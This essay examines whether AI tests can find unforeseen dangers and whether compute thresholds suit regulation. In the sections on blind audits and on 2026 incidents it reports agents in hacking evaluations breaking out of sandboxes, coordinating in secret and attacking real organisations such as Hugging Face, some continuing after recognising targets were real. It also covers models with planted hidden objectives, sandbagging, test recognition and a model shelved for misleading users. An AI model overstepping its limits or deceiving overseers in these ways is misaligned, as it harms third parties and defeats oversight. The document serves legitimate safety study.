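In April Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted that other companies would release models with similar powers to Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. Nobody can say whether the forecast failed, because "similar powers" could refer to different skills and to different versions of Mythos Preview. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the 32-step attack in three attempts out of ten, the same rate as Mythos Preview in April, which suggests that Graham's estimate was much too long. But AISI had by then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six attempts out of ten, and Epoch AI considers the version that partners received much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

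Forecasts with exact terms would do more to settle the dispute. Before training begins, the developer and some outside forecasters would each write down the probability that the finished model will reach certain scores on tests of dangerous abilities. They would specify the version of the model, the tools it may use and how much computing power it may use on each attempt. AISI found that models kept improving as it let them use more computing power, so a forecast that doesn't specify the amount could prove right or wrong depending on how much the tester allows. The forecasters would give their forecasts to a regulator or another third party, and an independent tester would run the tests after training.

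The Brier score could then rank the forecasters. Suppose one gave a 10% chance that Heron, the hypothetical model, would take over the imitation hospital network, and another gave 60%. If Heron did, the first would score 0.81 and the second 0.16, where lower scores are better. One result proves little, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. After several models and perhaps 100 questions, it would be fairly clear whether the forecasters knew more than someone who only extended the previous trend.

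If they did, and few results fell far outside the ranges they gave, a regulator could reasonably attribute most surprises about known dangers to a failure to measure. Governments could then use the forecasts to decide when to strengthen hospitals' defences. If the forecast errors stayed large even with good tests and experienced forecasters, the case for keeping large safety margins would be much stronger.

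These scores would cover only abilities that somebody had thought to ask about. The developer would therefore also need to record every important ability discovered after training and note whether any registered question had covered it. A long list of discoveries that matched no question would be the best available evidence that broad models can still surprise their developers.

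## Whether tests can find a danger nobody has described

A developer that cannot predict all of its next model's abilities has to look for dangers in the finished model. Testers can use well-understood mathematics to estimate how rare a failure is if someone has already described it. It is much less clear how often they find failures that nobody has described. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers hide a behaviour in a model for others to find, and from accidents during testing in 2026.

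### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model fails in a proportion p of its uses and that a tester runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean record, the tester sets this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes every one of n tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 3 out of every n uses. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 failures in 100,000 uses, which allows up to 30,000 failures in a billion uses.

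| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Society can tolerate 30,000 wrong train times from an AI model, but it may not be able to tolerate one working design for a pandemic pathogen. No feasible number of passed tests gives enough assurance against a failure that serious.

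Even these figures hold only if the tests are a random sample of real uses. Suppose that one request in 1,000 to Heron, the hypothetical model, comes from a hospital pharmacy, and that none of the company's 100,000 tests resembles such a request. Heron could mishandle every pharmacy request, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses, and still pass every test. A random sample of 100,000 real requests would include about 100 from pharmacies, but before release there are no real requests to sample. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for inputs that cause failures.

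Independent test questions are also hard to write. A model that handles one version of a question well will probably handle slightly reworded versions well too, so a tester may learn little more from 1,000 versions of it than from one.

The formula also assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see it, but each of Heron's early drug orders looks sensible by itself. A tester who marked the 100 pharmacy requests one at a time might record 100 successes, because the shortage appears only when somebody adds up the orders.

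### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use handle billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to make up for this difference by getting more information from each test. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful. But a model's answers vary, and a request that it almost always refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by having the model answer the same request many times, or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

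Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. As people send more requests, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) falls as a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by roughly the same fraction.

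Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, or 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%, or 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the next exponents are 2.25 and about 1.7. The developer can then forecast that the worst request in 10,000 will succeed about 0.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time, without testing that many requests. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest values in the sample.

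The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts for the single worst request were less accurate. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of these came within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. These errors were mostly in forecasts of tiny probabilities. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

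Another experiment covered behaviour that no attacker had requested. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions, each with its own job and personality, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used a small sample to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice, and their forecasts were wrong by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 for questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice the likelier one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because their own tests have shown nothing wrong. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does when it has real work and tools.

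The method improves on counting failures because it can warn a developer before the first failure occurs. However, the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when later requests differ in kind from those in the test. Someone must also write a rule for which answers count as failures, and nobody could have written one for a drug shortage they had not imagined. The method can therefore forecast how often a described behaviour will occur, but it cannot suggest a new one.

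### Why testers overlook dangers

A common reason for missing a dangerous ability is that testers don't draw out everything the model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed improvements to finished models, such as connecting them to tools, and estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Testing a model without such improvements can therefore greatly understate what customers will get out of it.

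The effort a model puts into a task can also change its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that did an exceptionally large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the July attack on Hugging Face. Some agents turned to increasingly risky strategies as they reasoned for longer. A tester who stopped each agent early to save money might have seen only ordinary, failed attempts to solve the problem.

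Test results also depend on the setting. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into the computers around it during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but a test of the product could miss a danger in the version that staff use for research, which was the version that did the damage in this case.

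A model that recognises a test may behave well just to pass, or behave badly because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use, using records of 413 tests and 333 real uses. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series did best. Weak elicitation affects this measurement too, since a fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08.

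A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or may not act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Recognising a test can therefore make a good result useless as evidence even if it doesn't change the model's behaviour, because the evaluator can't tell whether it did.

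### Searching without a fixed list

Better elicitation and more realistic settings help testers find dangers they are already looking for. To find others, they need a way to decide where to look. The EU's Code of Practice requires open-ended testing mainly to explore risks a company has already identified, but researchers have built tools that search more widely.

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". The search begins with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round the scientist receives a random selection from the archive and writes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is different enough to be interesting.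 The subject then tries the task several times, and the result goes into the archive as an ability or a failure.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and the interpretation of legal texts. Each task cost about ten cents. GPT-4o's performance was uneven. It solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to follow three simple instructions for changing a sentence, and did not replace the word "dog" with "cat". Lu and colleagues then gave all the tasks to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. A developer could similarly keep the tasks generated with one model and use them to test the next.

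People who examined the tasks judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human ones, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1, a measure that reflects both false passes and false failures. Agreement was lower on the tasks that people found very difficult, and the automatic judge was slightly too generous. For example, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from drawings of its front, side and top. It called the object a pyramid and gave it two different heights, yet the paper presents this as a surprising success. A judge that accepts such an answer could overstate a model's abilities or miss an important mistake.

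About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was not exhausted. This figure doesn't measure the share of GPT-4o's abilities that remained undiscovered, because the scientist was deliberately looking for new tasks and could propose only those it could think of. When the same model plays both roles, the scientist may also have the subject's blind spots. A frontier developer can't easily avoid using the same model for both if its newest model is stronger than any other available.

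Finding an ability is also different from finding a danger. Testers running such a search might well discover that Heron can manage a pharmacy's stock, and record this as a success. Someone would still have to ask what would happen if hundreds of pharmacies used it at once.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) searches for troubling behaviour instead of abilities. A person writes a short "seed" describing a situation. An automated agent turns it into a long conversation with the model under test, using simulated users and tools, and Petri scores and summarises the result. Anthropic expects researchers to need only minutes of work to test a hunch about a model. Petri's first trial used 111 seeds on 14 frontier models and brought out deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, cooperation with harmful requests and, in some models, whistleblowing.

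The seeds strongly influence what Petri can find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that the standard seeds concentrate on a fairly narrow set of situations, many of them opportunities for serious sabotage. Bloom, a related tool, also builds its tests of behaviour from seeds. Both tools let a tester follow up far more ideas than before, but the quality of the search still depends on having the right idea or coming across it along the way.

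### Blind audits

When a search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may be poor. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to investigate. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from its training process in ways its developers did not intend. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Teams did worse in a later experiment on models that deliberately underperformed, which they could not identify through conversation alone.

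Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and an investigator who knows the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four versions of a model, using different training methods, and trained all 56 models not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

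Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was 22.2%.

Some of the failures show how hard it is to find a behaviour without being told what to look for. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behaviour for flattery and gave the wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that finding the right explanation among a huge number of possibilities is harder than checking one that has been suggested.

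Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation, since it had no reason to claim to work for Anthropic. When the agent got the model to write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users often said they worked for Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A very large number of ordinary tests can therefore miss a behaviour that depends on who is asking, even if it is easy to confirm once someone has the right clue.

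More information sometimes made the agent worse. Summaries of Petri's conversations helped it identify a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 in 64 attempts. But the summaries distracted it from a model that withheld information to protect animals, and its successes there fell from 60 to 37. Agents that had read the summaries asked about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to check ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. People who work from a developer's hazard list may make the same mistake.

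These success rates probably overestimate the chance of finding an unknown danger in a real model. The agent had been told that there was something to find, and it was allowed ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than one that develops by itself during ordinary training. But a stronger agent with more time would probably find more, and a developer can also examine the model's training data.

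### What came to light in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents had attacked real targets during tests of the agents' hacking skills. None of the three had designed its tests to look for this behaviour.

OpenAI's agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had expected them to work in sealed environments and those with separate tasks to have no contact with each other. Many got stuck on the test, which had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the problems the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among these 198. The agents looked for answers in other organisations' systems and broke into Hugging Face, partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark their work. The attack did not improve their scores.

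People at OpenAI had seen parts of this weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. While repairing the affected service in early July, the security team wiped the message board without understanding what it was, and the agents built another. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity three days later, and on 20 July the company connected it to the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials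 and learned that they were no longer valid.

Most of this was a new instance of a known danger. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems cheat to earn rewards, and the EU's Code already listed cyberattacks and loss of control. The cooperation between agents comes closer to a new kind of danger. Some agents abandoned their own problems to help the group, others accepted its instructions after first doubting that the attack was allowed, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI believes this cooperation developed from training in which agents were supposed to work together. A tester looking for loss of control would normally have watched one agent at a time, with little reason to check whether agents on unrelated tasks were pooling their work.

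The attack is therefore mixed evidence on whether tests can reveal an unforeseen danger. Someone noticed the unfamiliar behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, but nobody with the power to stop the tests understood its importance. OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using lessons from this incident, so the claim may overstate how well they would detect a danger that is new to them.

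The outside investigation did not explain the earliest signs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

Anthropic expected its cybersecurity tests to be sealed off and told the models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search through the records of 141,006 test runs found six in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed a database with several hundred rows of real data.

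Anthropic did not notice the three incidents when they happened, and neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had detected the activity. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, but the company had not searched them thoroughly for such incidents until another company's accident gave it a reason to.

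Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the runs had been independent and equally risky, a company that carried out 10,000 would have had about a 65% chance of seeing no incident. But they were neither independent nor equally risky, since four of the six involved the same exercise and organisation. A company that left out that exercise would have missed most of the evidence, however often it repeated the others.

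Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were attacking simulated targets. That explanation fits some runs better than others. In all four runs of the shared exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The harm was a new instance of a listed danger, but it came about in a less familiar way. Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test, and here models mistook the real world for one.

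AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, with some safety filters switched off, according to Cyber Daily. It presumably expected them to use that access only for the exercise. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs. The activity began on 25 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. AISI says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

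This was a new instance of a known danger, because OpenAI had publicly described a similar attack four days before the activity began. Even so, AISI learned of it from its network security and not from the evaluation. About one run in 12 went wrong, so 30 runs would probably have revealed the problem to anyone reading the records as they came in. The behaviour was common in this setting, and more tests would have added little, but the evaluation had nobody and nothing watching for it.

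### A model that failed its tests

Testing is most useful when it changes a decision, as it did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for misleading users and exceeding its instructions.

These dangers were familiar by then. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had said it was training models to keep to their original task and permissions, so its staff knew what to look for and had recent reasons to take it seriously. Tests for the danger followed that accident, and the next model failed them before it reached customers. The behaviour must also have been frequent enough to appear in a limited number of tests.

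The case is strong evidence that tests can catch a danger someone has described, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on the results. OpenAI gave up a planned product, which is a better sign of a working process than a test report that changes nothing. But the case is weak evidence that tests can catch a danger nobody has described, because without the July attack, the company might have judged the same behaviour a tolerable fault in an otherwise capable model.

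### Evidence that would settle the question

Large blind audits would provide the most direct evidence. An independent body would plant dangers in some copies of a frontier model, leave other copies unaltered, and give them all to the people who normally test models before release. The testers would not know what the dangers were or which copies contained them. Without the unaltered copies, a team could score well by raising an alarm about every model.

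The people who choose the dangers should be unfamiliar with the testers' lists. A pharmacist, a fraud investigator and a teacher would probably think of different problems from those that AI companies already test for. The organisers would need many examples. If testers found 12 of 20 dangers, the 95% interval for their true success rate would be about 36% to 81%, which is too wide to conclude much from. If they found 60 of 100, it would be about 50% to 70%. The organisers should report results for listed and unlisted kinds of danger separately, because a team might find nearly all of the listed kinds and few of the unlisted ones.

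An audit of this kind would still be easier than auditing a real model, because planted behaviours may leave clearer traces and because somebody was able to imagine them. If testers did badly anyway, regulators would have good reason to doubt that a clean report on a real model is strong evidence against unlisted dangers. A good result would be encouraging but would need support from experience with real models.

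That support could come from published counts. For each model, the developer would report how many serious problems people found before and after release, who found them, and whether each was of a kind already on its list. The last detail could change the conclusion. Suppose testers find 45 problems of listed kinds and 2 of unlisted kinds before release, and users later find 5 more of listed kinds and 8 of unlisted kinds. Testers have then found 78% of all the known problems before release, but only 20% of the unlisted kinds.

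Such counts are easy to distort. A developer can keep the second figure low by not looking for problems after release, so outsiders would need access to the model and somewhere to report what they find. The counts should also include models that a developer withheld, like GPT-6.1 Astra, because those are the cases in which testing did the most good.

Two teams that work separately could also estimate how many problems both have missed, much as biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose one team finds 30 problems and the other finds 20, with 10 in common. The second team has found a third of the first team's problems. If it has also found a third of all the problems there are, the total is 60, of which the teams have found 40 and missed 20. The estimate would be too low if both teams overlooked the same difficult problems, as they might if they had trained in the same field and used the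 same tools.

Counting incidents reveals little about their causes, so outsiders also need to investigate the serious ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants these investigations to establish whether a behaviour came from particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For unforeseen risks, investigators should also ask when somebody could first have noticed the behaviour and what that person would have needed to know. In OpenAI's case, that would mean starting in May.

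## Whether breadth and computing power are the right triggers

Searching a model for dangers that nobody has described takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, so a law has to choose which developers must do it. A law that used breadth alone would cover far too many, because thousands of small models can chat, translate and write code, and each has an open-ended list of hazards. But most of them are worse at these tasks than models that millions of people have already used, and that use has revealed many of the problems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* states the usual assumption that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones.

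Legislators therefore look for models that are both broad and unusually capable. Nobody can measure either property before training, so laws use the number of training operations instead. The EU treats this number as a sign of both. According to *Neu*, an article in the German Digital Magazin, a model counts as general-purpose from 10^23 operations, unless it is specialised for a task such as weather forecasting or transcription. The heavier duties begin at 10^25.

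### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute for a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25, which crosses the threshold. The extra text would hardly change what the model can do, but its provider would take on the full set of duties for systemic risk.

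The same model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. A developer would more likely increase both parameters and tokens, for example to 320 billion parameters and 53 trillion tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that renting processors for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These estimates exclude staff and earlier experiments.

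The result also depends on which operations count. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large training run, partly because customers fine-tune models repeatedly. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation, but 14% in one large case. An extra 14% would push the model with 15 trillion tokens over the EU threshold, while an extra 1% would not. Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, so counting only the first run could now omit a large part of the total.

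### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models need further scrutiny. A large training run needs thousands of expensive processors, so a company plans it carefully and can estimate beforehand how much compute it will use. The company can then protect the model from theft during training. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. To avoid scrutiny, a developer could deliberately lower a test score without weakening its model, but if it cut training compute and kept the same methods, it would usually get a less capable model.

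Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to increase its ability, which tends to increase risk, but each link is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5. They would therefore use the compute threshold to decide who must report and test, and use the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act roughly follows this approach, since a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

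*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that mistakes do little harm when the duty is light. If a register of large models includes a harmless one, its developer just fills in unnecessary forms. This defence fits the American disclosure laws better than the EU's Code, which asks for outside testers and weeks of evaluation.

### Small models and arbitrary numbers

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds are likely to fail. She points out that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for instance, easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

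The formula counts training tokens as well as parameters, but the results still support her point. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama-3 8B came out seven months later and performed better with about a fifth of the compute, because its developers had better data and methods.

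Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Both observations can be true, because the leading models at any one time tend to use the most compute, while the ability that a given amount of compute produces rises every year. Training compute is therefore a fairly good way to identify this year's most advanced models, but a poor way to mark a fixed level of danger.

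Hooker also objects that no law includes a justification for its threshold of 10^25 or 10^26. Some problems that grow with size, such as leaking memorised private data, appear in models far below both thresholds. She concludes that the thresholds rest on a belief that larger models will bring unforeseen risks, and doubts that anyone can say at what size those risks appear. Her doubt is a good reason not to treat a model just under the threshold as safe, but it doesn't show that a larger model needs no extra testing, because that model's risks are hard to predict too.

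Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, together with an index of several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay and also favours moving thresholds. Cohere, where she led the research laboratory, builds language models and has a commercial interest in who must comply.

### Which way the line should move

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler report that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods also halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months.

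A regulator who wants to catch unfamiliar abilities should set the computing threshold to follow the leading models, which would mean raising it from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. But a regulator who had found a dangerous ability in models at 10^25, and wanted to cover every later model that had it, would have to lower the threshold to about 1.3 × 10^24 over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 128, so a single threshold could not serve both purposes.

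The rising threshold makes more sense for unforeseen risks, because people have had time to learn what older levels of ability can do. For a known danger, testing for the ability directly would be more accurate than counting operations.

### Computing power spent after training

A threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute used to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below the threshold could match models above it if its user gives it far more compute for each task. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents that reasoned longest played the main part, suggests how much this can matter. Extra compute helps only up to a point, and a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual amount. Counting this compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would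 be below it for one customer and above it for another.

Developers can also train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the smaller "student" may be nearly as capable as its "teacher" and still stay under 10^25 operations. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generated all of that text, generating it would take about 1.6 × 10^25 more, and counting those operations, as the AI Act's recital does, would put the student over the threshold. If the teacher generated only a tenth of the text, the total would be about 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

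The Commission can still designate such a student model, because the Act's basic test is capability, but someone first has to notice how capable it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts distillation, heavier use of compute after training and more efficient algorithms among the main threats to compute-based rules. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute. They already have a strong reason to do so, because processors are expensive.

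### How many models cross the lines

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Its range for the EU threshold was wide, from 103 to 306 models.

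Even counts of existing models are partly guesswork. To find models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, Epoch AI looks for any whose test scores match those of the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. It therefore infers compute from ability, while the law does the opposite. The Commission's requests for information can't be used to identify these models either, since they also covered copyright.

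The chairs of the Code's safety chapter, who had assumed 5 to 15 providers when they wrote it, warned that there might be hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years (Future of Life Institute hosts their statement). Those models could come from a smaller number of companies, since one company can release many, but far more than 15 companies can afford a $7 million training run. With 165 models, the AI Office's safety team, at its July 2026 size, would have had more than four models per employee.

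The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest it, explore other measures, and state that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it.

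LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. As of April, the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Without clearer criteria, it would be hard to judge whether a new threshold was better than the old one.

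### Narrow systems that are dangerous

Compute thresholds for general-purpose models do not cover a small, specialised model that can help someone make a weapon. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to design toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be more poisonous. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many would work.

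Current biological design tools are larger. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifth of the EU threshold. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data.

Supporters of special rules for broad models answer that targeted laws suit narrow tools, whose dangers are foreseeable. A toxicologist can list the main ways to misuse a program that designs molecules much more easily than anyone can list the ways to misuse a chatbot. Lawmakers can then control dangerous chemicals or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, whichever model a customer used.

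The drug-discovery case only partly supports this answer. Its researchers had worked in the field for years, yet they wrote that the idea of misuse had never occurred to them until they were invited to speak at a conference on weapons control. A specialist in chemical weapons could have foreseen the danger they missed. A targeted law can address this by making developers consult such a specialist, which is far easier than asking them to imagine every use of a general-purpose model.

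Targeted controls can fail too. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar. Some of the screening programs that DNA suppliers use missed many of the new versions. After software updates, the programs still missed about 3% of those most likely to work. The researchers found this new instance of a known danger because they knew what to look for.

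A separate compute threshold for biology would probably work badly. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful could cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and researchers know less about how the tools' abilities grow with scale.

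Narrow and broad models can also be dangerous together. A general-purpose agent might run a design tool for someone who lacks the training to use it. Testers who examine the agent and the tool only separately could miss this danger.

### Other ways to choose

Legislators could replace compute with another trigger or combine several. The main options become measurable at different times and miss different models:

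| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | What it catches best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The most advanced broad models | Efficient, distilled and narrow models |
| Tests of ability and safety | During or after training | Models with a listed danger | Dangers that no test covers |
| Number of users | After release | Harms from wide reliance | Models still in testing |
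| Developer's revenue | Before training | Companies that can afford the duties | Dangerous models from new companies |

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes using two triggers together: high general ability and a demonstrated tendency to cause particular harms. Every general-purpose model would first take fairly cheap tests of ability, with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a set level, and models meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would then take more demanding tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. Experts would update the tests regularly.

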